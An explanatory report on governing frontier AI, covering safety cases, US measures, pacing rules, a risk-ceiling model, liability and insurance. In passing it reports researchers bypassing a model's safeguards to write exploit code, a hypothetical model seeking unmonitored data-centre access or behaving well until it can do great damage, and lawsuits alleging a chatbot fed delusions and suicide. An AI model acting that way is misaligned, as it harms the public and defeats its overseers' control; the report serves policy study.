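Evidence for approval often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It might begin with the claim that a model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that filters block dangerous answers and that staff would notice people trying to get around the filters. Each claim needs evidence, and the assessor looks for the claim with the weakest support.

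A safety case requires a developer seeking approval to show that no serious failure is likely, instead of relying on an auditor to find one. Ambiguous results, such as those from Anthropic's trial of biological risk, would therefore count against release.

The evidence also has to support the specific claim being made. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of US policy that summer, describes a filter that Anthropic built after researchers found a way around a model's safeguards. The filter blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI called it "extraordinarily strong". This is good evidence that the technique no longer works, but only weakly suggests that the filter would stop techniques nobody has tried.

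A safety case can also cover a company's continuing operations. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that developers might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

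### Models that stay inside the company

Requiring approval only before public release leaves out models that developers keep internal, such as the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack. Internal models also matter because developers use them to build the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

A slow approval process could increase the risk from internal use. While a model waits for approval, the developer can't sell it but can still use it for research. The developer's internal models may then get further ahead of those outsiders have seen.

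Governments could require approval before internal use or before training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's November proposals include mandatory risk assessments at both points. Before training there is no model to test, so an assessor can assess only the developer's forecasts, security and plans. After training, testing can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the rules would also have to cover testing conditions.

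### Federal measures in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal law had set up a general system for approving AI models before release. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reported in late November that the administration favoured voluntary measures and that Congress had passed none of the bipartisan bills on frontier safety.

| Measure | Main contents | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
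|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | 30 days of government access to certain models before release | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Agencies passed their 1 August deadline without publicly confirming a framework |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Safety reports and independent verification; three-year preemption of state frontier safety laws | None | Discussion draft, published on 4 June |
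| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published risk frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers | None unless enacted | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | Signed by six technology companies |

The executive order gives officials a month to look for dangerous abilities and prepare defences, but only if the developer cooperates. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that declines therefore faces no fine under the order, although it may worry about offending a government that has other powers.

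Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and then introduced the FRONTIER Act as part of the same effort. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for risk frameworks and license private verifiers, which the largest developers would have to hire. This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than to an approval system. The act would mainly raise p, the chance of a fine, by making violations easier to find.

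If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass a bill but that the White House might be unenthusiastic.

The leading companies have signed the accord, but they face no legal penalty for ignoring it. The Associated Press reported that it also provides for a board committee. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside companies. A signatory can't be sure that its rivals will keep their word, so the accord does little to reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

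### Export controls as an improvised gate

The government took two commercial models off the market in June 2026, using powers designed for exports. According to Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to share Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

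Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to write code that exploited software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives said in a signed letter that the threat was overstated. Almost 20 days later, the department lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its frontier models, quickly share information about ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for joint research.

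The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly, and why an approval process needs published steps. Anthropic had no standard to meet beforehand. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back but did not say what would justify doing so. In August, five senators asked the administration which standards, legal powers and agencies apply, and how a company can challenge a restriction.

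The lack of a standard seriously weakens developers' incentives. If they don't know which safeguards would prevent a shutdown, the threat gives them little reason to choose one safeguard over another. They may get more protection from good relations with officials.

### Four rules for slowing development

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for controlling the pace of AI development in the United States. It recommended starting with the simplest and moving towards rules that would work better but are harder to enforce.

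The simplest limit is a temporary pause. Companies would have to stop training or improving frontier models, including internal ones, but could still earn revenue by using all their computing power to serve customers. The pause would not halt progress completely, because companies could generate training data beforehand and engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

Compute floors would require a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to approved uses. In one example, at least 70% would go to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of the research they count toward the 25%.

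Publication reduces the incentive to cheat. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would yield an improvement worth $30 million to the company if kept secret. If rivals can copy the improvement, it might be worth only $5 million to the company, which then has no reason to run the experiment. However, companies may keep their best code out of published safety studies, making those studies less relevant to real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and letting auditors approve some redactions.

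Under a research lag, companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would probably get new models before developers could use them to build better ones. The lag would also reduce the advantage of finishing first, because a developer could not immediately use its new model to build the next. It would have the largest effect if AI were greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to burden developers little.

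The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay below the ceiling by slowing down, withdrawing a misbehaving model, or choosing a safer design. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormous by the standards of aviation, where US regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures.

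### Amodei's plan and embedded evaluators

Amodei called for binding tests before he proposed a general slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Ojha summarises his demand in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* as a move "from transparency to control", with mandatory outside testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

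In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

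He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on how much safety research now reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. They could also confirm a pause such as Anthropic's, which rivals otherwise have to trust without verification.

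Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can restrict them or ask them to leave.

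Amodei's November essay went further, proposing that companies wait 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that fail safety tests. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, adds that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The AI Futures Project's example of nine months is at least three times as long as the wait Amodei proposed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposed waits were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

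### When a risk ceiling conflicts with a deadline

A government might promise to keep risk below a ceiling and to limit delay so that a foreign rival doesn't catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, examines whether a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of control over AI. Safety knowledge, S, reduces the monthly hazard of every later model. If h is the final model's hazard with no safety knowledge and c is the ceiling, the developer must satisfy

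h × e^(−S) ≤ c, or S ≥ ln(h/c)

The scenario runs from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At the end, the hazard rate h is 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe about 94% likely within a month. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. To meet it, safety research must cut the final hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires a stock of knowledge of about 4.05.

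If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, it gains at most 0.236a units of knowledge a month, where a is the productivity of research and equals 1 in the central case. Gaining the required 4.05 units therefore takes at least 4.05/(0.236a), or 17.2/a, months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government will accept 12 more, so the limit is 30 months. If a is 1, the research takes at least 17.2 months, well within the limit. If a is 0.5, the research alone takes more than 34 months, so no rule can meet both the knowledge requirement and the time limit. Meeting both requires a to be at least 0.57.

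If productivity is at least 0.69, the developer can keep both promises by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then repeating its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research that would have needed half of it now needs only an eighth, and the developer gives the rest to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case.

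Customers lose 13% of the value of services averaged over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company would be unlikely to survive this without outside money. If the government could be confident that productivity was at least 1, a less drastic version with 7.5 months of initial safety research would reduce the five-year value of services by 4.1% and also leave a risk of about 8%.

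These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, not measurements. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of acceptable delay come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to fit the project's judgement that regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Other forecasts are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. These numbers affect how severe the conflict between a ceiling and a deadline is, but not whether it exists.

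Gan also compares rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Full-speed risk is 75% in every one.

| Rule | What auditors would have to check | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety research | That capability research has stopped and safety research uses the power | Falls by 21 to 68 percentage points |
| Compute floors | How the company uses its computing power and whether it publishes its safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
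| Research lag | Which models help with capability research | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | The risk itself | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule, a ceiling, has both the best result and the worst. It delays development mostly near the end, when the models already in use are dangerous, so each extra month adds exposure to them. That delay is worthwhile only if it produces enough safety knowledge. The comparison may be unfair to the ceiling, because Gan's version only slows development and moves computing power to safety research, while a real company could also withdraw a dangerous model.

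A monthly ceiling on risk also offers less protection than it seems to. If three companies stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77%. A government that cares about the total risk would also need to limit it directly.

### Rivals abroad

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. These reactions suggest that an international agreement on pacing may be hard to reach.

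Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is feasible and already under way, but that regulating frontier research faces structural obstacles. One obstacle is foreign research, which would also be a problem for an adaptive speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, because no national regulator controls foreign developers.

Supporters of pacing reply that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to steal or to train their own models on. Amodei would combine pacing with controls on chip exports and better protection against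 theft.

These replies support a limited delay better than an open-ended one. Copying explains only part of China's progress, and estimates of the lead could be wrong. Restrictions on selling American models can also push customers towards Chinese models with published weights, as the five senators warned. A pause on training avoids much of this problem, since companies can keep selling their existing models.

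### Large developers and their smaller rivals

Approval costs weigh most on smaller companies. The $20 million of tests in the earlier example would equal 4% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.04% for Anthropic at its May 2026 rate. Several bills therefore exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs.

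Pacing could also protect whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but objects to letting Amodei set its terms while Anthropic is winning the race. Ojha replies that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is some evidence that Amodei is sincere, but his proposal could still favour Anthropic.

A company's lobbying is a better test of what it wants than its public statements. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. *Dario Amodei Again Urges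 Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside the company.

### Whether regulators have the skill

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the risk ceiling they propose. It needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and a government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked.

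In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulation for now and build the expertise to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This would reduce the risk of bad early rules, but it would leave developers free to keep racing unless governments adopted some simple limits in the meantime.

Compute floors and research lags suit a regulator with limited skill because officials can check computing records, published research and the date a model finished training, rather than having to estimate the chance of catastrophe. They would still need people inside the companies who can tell whether a model is answering a customer or helping to design its successor.

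## Liability and insurance

Liability requires less foresight from regulators than approval rules do, because the developer has to do the forecasting. Before release, the developer can estimate what it might have to pay for harm the model causes and how much a safeguard would reduce that sum, which is the term qH in the accounting rule.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Weil, a law professor, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way.

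Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected cost of $100 million. A $40 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected cost to $20 million. A developer that can pay for the harm in full would adopt the safeguard under either strict liability or negligence. The safeguard reduces its expected liability by $80 million under strict liability and by the whole $100 million under negligence, because a negligence rule doesn't hold a developer that took reasonable care liable for the accidents that still happen.

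Negligence and strict liability can lead the developer to different decisions about releasing the model. If it expects to earn $15 million after paying for the safeguard, it releases the model under negligence and leaves other people to bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it would lose $5 million on average, so it holds the model back. Strict liability also rewards a developer for finding precautions that no court would have thought to require, which matters in a field with few settled standards of care. But it may also lead a developer to withhold a model whose benefits to the public exceed the harm, because the developer pays for all of the harm and collects only part of the benefits.

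### When a developer can't pay

Now suppose the developer has only $1 billion. It can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm costs it $10 million on average instead of $100 million. The safeguard saves it only $8 million under strict liability or $10 million under negligence, so the developer won't spend $40 million on it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its expected loss and savings would be the same if the possible harm were $100 billion.

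Strict liability therefore doesn't solve this problem, and in the example, it gives the poorer developer slightly less reason to be careful than negligence does. The largest developers could pay for much more harm than a start-up could. With an expected market value above $1 trillion, Anthropic could probably raise $10 billion after an accident, although its value would fall just when it needed the money. But no company could pay for the disaster in Noema's example, in which an AI system kills a million people. US transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million in their planning, which would put the harm at $13 trillion.

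There are several ways to make a developer take into account harm it can't pay for. The table shows how each would work in the example, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | Saving from a $40 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Strict liability, developer has $1 billion | 10 | 2 | 8 |
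| Minimum capital of $6 billion | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Compulsory insurance, premium depends on the safeguard | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Compulsory insurance, same premium for everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Punitive damages of $900 million for small accidents | 105 | 21 | 84 |

A minimum capital rule makes the developer keep enough of its own money at stake, which in the example means more than $5 billion. Small companies might be unable to raise that much, so the rule could limit the market to the few companies that can.

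Compulsory insurance lets a smaller company stay in business, but it encourages care only if the insurer checks for safeguards and charges less when it finds them. In a talk described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposed that the required cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Charging for near misses

Insurance also cannot fully cover disasters that would bankrupt the insurer or leave no court to hear the case. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He proposes using punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, to charge developers for that risk when they cause a smaller accident.

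Suppose the developer with $1 billion also has a 10% chance of a small accident that does $50 million in harm, and the safeguard cuts this chance to 2%. A catastrophe would leave $9 billion in harm unpaid, or an expected $90 million at a 1% chance. If a court adds $900 million to the damages for a small accident, the developer's expected damages rise by the same $90 million, which gives it a reason to buy the safeguard.

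The developer might instead buy a cheaper measure that prevents only the small accidents. If a $20 million filter cut their probability from 10% to 1% but did nothing about the catastrophe, it would save the developer about $86 million. The catastrophe would be just as likely, and the public would lose the early warnings that small accidents provide. A discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raises this objection, and the reply is that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the catastrophic one. In this case, a court would have to recognize that the filter did not reduce the risk of catastrophe, which requires expertise that regulators often lack.

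Weil also concedes that the scheme deters only large disasters associated with more probable small ones. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses to charge for. If the possible harm in the example were $100 billion, the right punitive award would be $9.9 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either.

American law would have to change before courts could do this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law falls short mainly because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the example is 18 times.

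### The European directive on defective products

The EU has extended strict liability to software, though in a narrower form than Weil wants. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Older models stay under the 1985 rules, but developers replace models so often that the directive will soon cover most AI in use. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial update can also bring an older product under the new rules.

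Several provisions make it harder for a developer to escape payment:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.
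- The developer remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- A contract can't remove the liability, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce it.

The rule on updates gives a developer a reason to keep repairing a model after release. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But that time includes the whole period the developer controls the product, so a company that runs a model on its own servers can't safely ignore a flaw that researchers discover after release.

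The directive's largest gap is its limits on who can claim and for what. It compensates natural persons for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover its losses from the July break-in. A developer also isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so accidents during testing may not be covered. The directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance, though it lets countries compensate the victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money.

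A second European law, the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, might have helped companies such as Hugging Face. It covered claims based on fault and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, would have eased claimants' burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and sometimes presumed causation. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw little prospect of agreement among governments, so businesses must rely on contracts and each country's own fault rules.

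Even the directive that survived will take effect unevenly, because each country has to write it into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and 13 countries as having made no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, and its courts will also be able to order suppliers and public authorities to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

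Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products and expects to finish its report in late 2027.

### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

American developers are subject to state negligence and product liability law, which courts are only beginning to apply to AI. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change it in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers who publish technical details about their AI tools from some lawsuits over professionals' use of those tools. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Since January 2026, California's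 AB 316 has stopped defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously.

The leading cases concern chatbots and vulnerable people. In early 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which allege wrongful death. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's design encouraged delusions and suicide.

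The court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, and product liability traditionally excludes services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) contrasts this position with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a court treated another company's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. That court also declined, at an early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. If other courts agree, developers will have to defend their design choices much as carmakers do.

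Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests them. The allegations are still unproven, but these cases could reach conduct before release, which much of product liability law does not cover.

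### Proving the cause and waiting for judgment

A developer discounts the damages it might owe by the chance that nobody can prove what its model did. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay in full saved $80 million by adopting the safeguard. If victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, it would save $24 million, which is less than the safeguard's $40 million cost, so it would not adopt it. The safeguard saves the developer money only if the chance of proof is above 50%.

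Causation is especially difficult to prove when another person decides to do the harm. Families of victims and survivors of an April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that the company could not have known the gunman's plans (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer could say much the same after a biological attack if the attacker could have found the instructions in a library.

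The same conversation can also raise different legal questions for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. His estate and his mother's are suing separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both cases continue, partly because whether the model's design caused her death is a different question from whether it caused his.

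That ruling came eight months after the deaths and decided only whether the two cases could proceed in parallel. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that, in the Florida litigation, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss amended claims 19 months after the shooting. If a case took eight years to reach a final judgment, a developer that releases two models a year would release 16 in that time.

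Delay also weakens the incentive that damages create, because companies discount future costs. A company that discounts at 10% a year treats an $80 million saving eight years away as worth about $37 million today, which is less than the safeguard costs. Interest on the award can offset some of this. Lawsuits may affect a developer sooner if they force it to hand over internal documents or frighten its customers, so the prospect of disclosure may influence it faster than the prospect of damages.

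Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main tool because it addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability largely as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Gans's theoretical ranking also favours liability, assuming that courts can make firms pay. That assumption is reasonable for harms to individual users, which are frequent enough for courts to develop standards, but it fails for the largest disasters, where a rule that applies before release has a clear advantage.

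### How insurers could supervise developers

Liability law applies after an accident, but an insurer can act before one. It can ask for test results, send inspectors, refuse to cover dangerous uses and charge less to developers with good safeguards. Insurers also have more reason than auditors to be strict, because they pay the claims if they are too lenient, while an auditor's client is happy with a clean report.

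AI risks are hard to insure, however. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe. AI models also change faster than claims arrive. Worse, thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer can cover many unrelated losses, such as house fires, with a modest reserve, but it needs a much larger one if those losses could all happen together.

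Cover for a rare disaster is expensive because an insurer that promises $10 billion needs access to nearly $10 billion. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them about $500 million a year. Adding the expected loss of $100 million a year brings the developer's premium to around $600 million. Spreading the same reserve over unrelated risks, such as earthquakes, would lower the price.

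Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators share liability for accidents. Each must buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, every operator contributes to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the act caps the industry's liability at about that amount. A similar fund would give AI developers a financial reason to watch one another's safety practices, but a similar cap would leave the public to bear any harm above it.

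### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers responded to AI by trying to avoid covering its risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, warned that the new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

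Exclusions can still influence a developer through its customers. A hospital whose insurer won't pay for a chatbot's mistakes may refuse to buy it, or insist that the developer cover the hospital's losses. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

Specialist cover does more to distinguish between them. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These products mostly protect businesses that use or sell AI applications, so they are better suited to losses from a chatbot's wrong answer than to the worst accidents a frontier model could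 cause.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, although one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the $10 billion harm in the example. If governments required much more cover today, developers might be unable to buy it at a reasonable price, in which case the requirement would effectively be a ban.

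### Liability and innovation

Critics of stronger liability worry that it will discourage useful inventions along with harmful ones. The German chamber of industry and commerce, for example, warned at a Bundestag hearing in April 2026 that the new law could make products more expensive. The best evidence on this comes from medicine.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, failed around 1990. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting afterward fell by roughly a third relative to patenting of other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change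 significantly.

Vitek could not pay damages, and its liability moved up the supply chain to DuPont, which could pay but earned very little from implants. A frontier developer could be in DuPont's position if a small medical start-up built a product on its model. The developer might therefore refuse to serve the start-up. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits, provided they had met the agreed specifications and had not made the implant themselves.

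More liability doesn't always mean less innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical-device patenting fell after US states limited healthcare providers' liability, presumably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high.

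The fall in implant patents wasn't necessarily a loss to patients, because patent counts don't show whether the implants that nobody invented would have helped or harmed them. Unlike DuPont, an AI developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use the model and fix it without withdrawing from the market.

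## Government purchasing

A government that buys AI can make safeguards a condition of the contract. It doesn't need a new law for this, and an agency can begin with its next purchase. The condition binds only developers that want the government's business, so its strength depends on how much that business is worth to them.

### What a contract is worth to a developer

A contract condition affects V, the term in the accounting rule for profit that depends on the safeguard. Suppose a developer has revenue of $5 billion a year, gets 5% of it from the government, and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit. The government's $250 million of purchases is worth $100 million in profit to the developer. The four weeks of tests in the first example cost $80 million more than they brought in, so a developer that releases one model a year will run them to keep the contract. If the government provided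 only 1% of revenue, the contract would be worth $20 million and the developer would refuse to run the tests. In this example, the condition works if the government provides more than 4% of the developer's revenue.

A developer that is short of computing power loses less by refusing a government contract, because it can sell the same capacity to other customers. If those customers would replace half of the lost profit, the contract adds only $50 million and the developer turns it down.

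The condition also protects private customers if the developer sells everyone the same product, but a separate government version may be cheaper. In the example, the developer could release the untested model to private customers immediately and give government offices a tested copy four weeks later. Testing that copy would cost $20 million, and maintaining it would cost another $10 million a year. The developer would keep $70 million of the contract's profit instead of $20 million.

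To prevent this, a government could buy only from developers that test a model before selling it to anyone. Developers would then face the full $80 million cost again, and those with few government sales would stop bidding.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users that the US military has used since March 2025. Its usage policy has fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and its monitoring software can't block a dangerous request.

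The government's actual share of revenue appears to be well below 5%, at least for one leading developer. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. That would be less than $46 million in 2025, or less than $502 million in 2026 if the same share applies to a total of about $50.2 billion.

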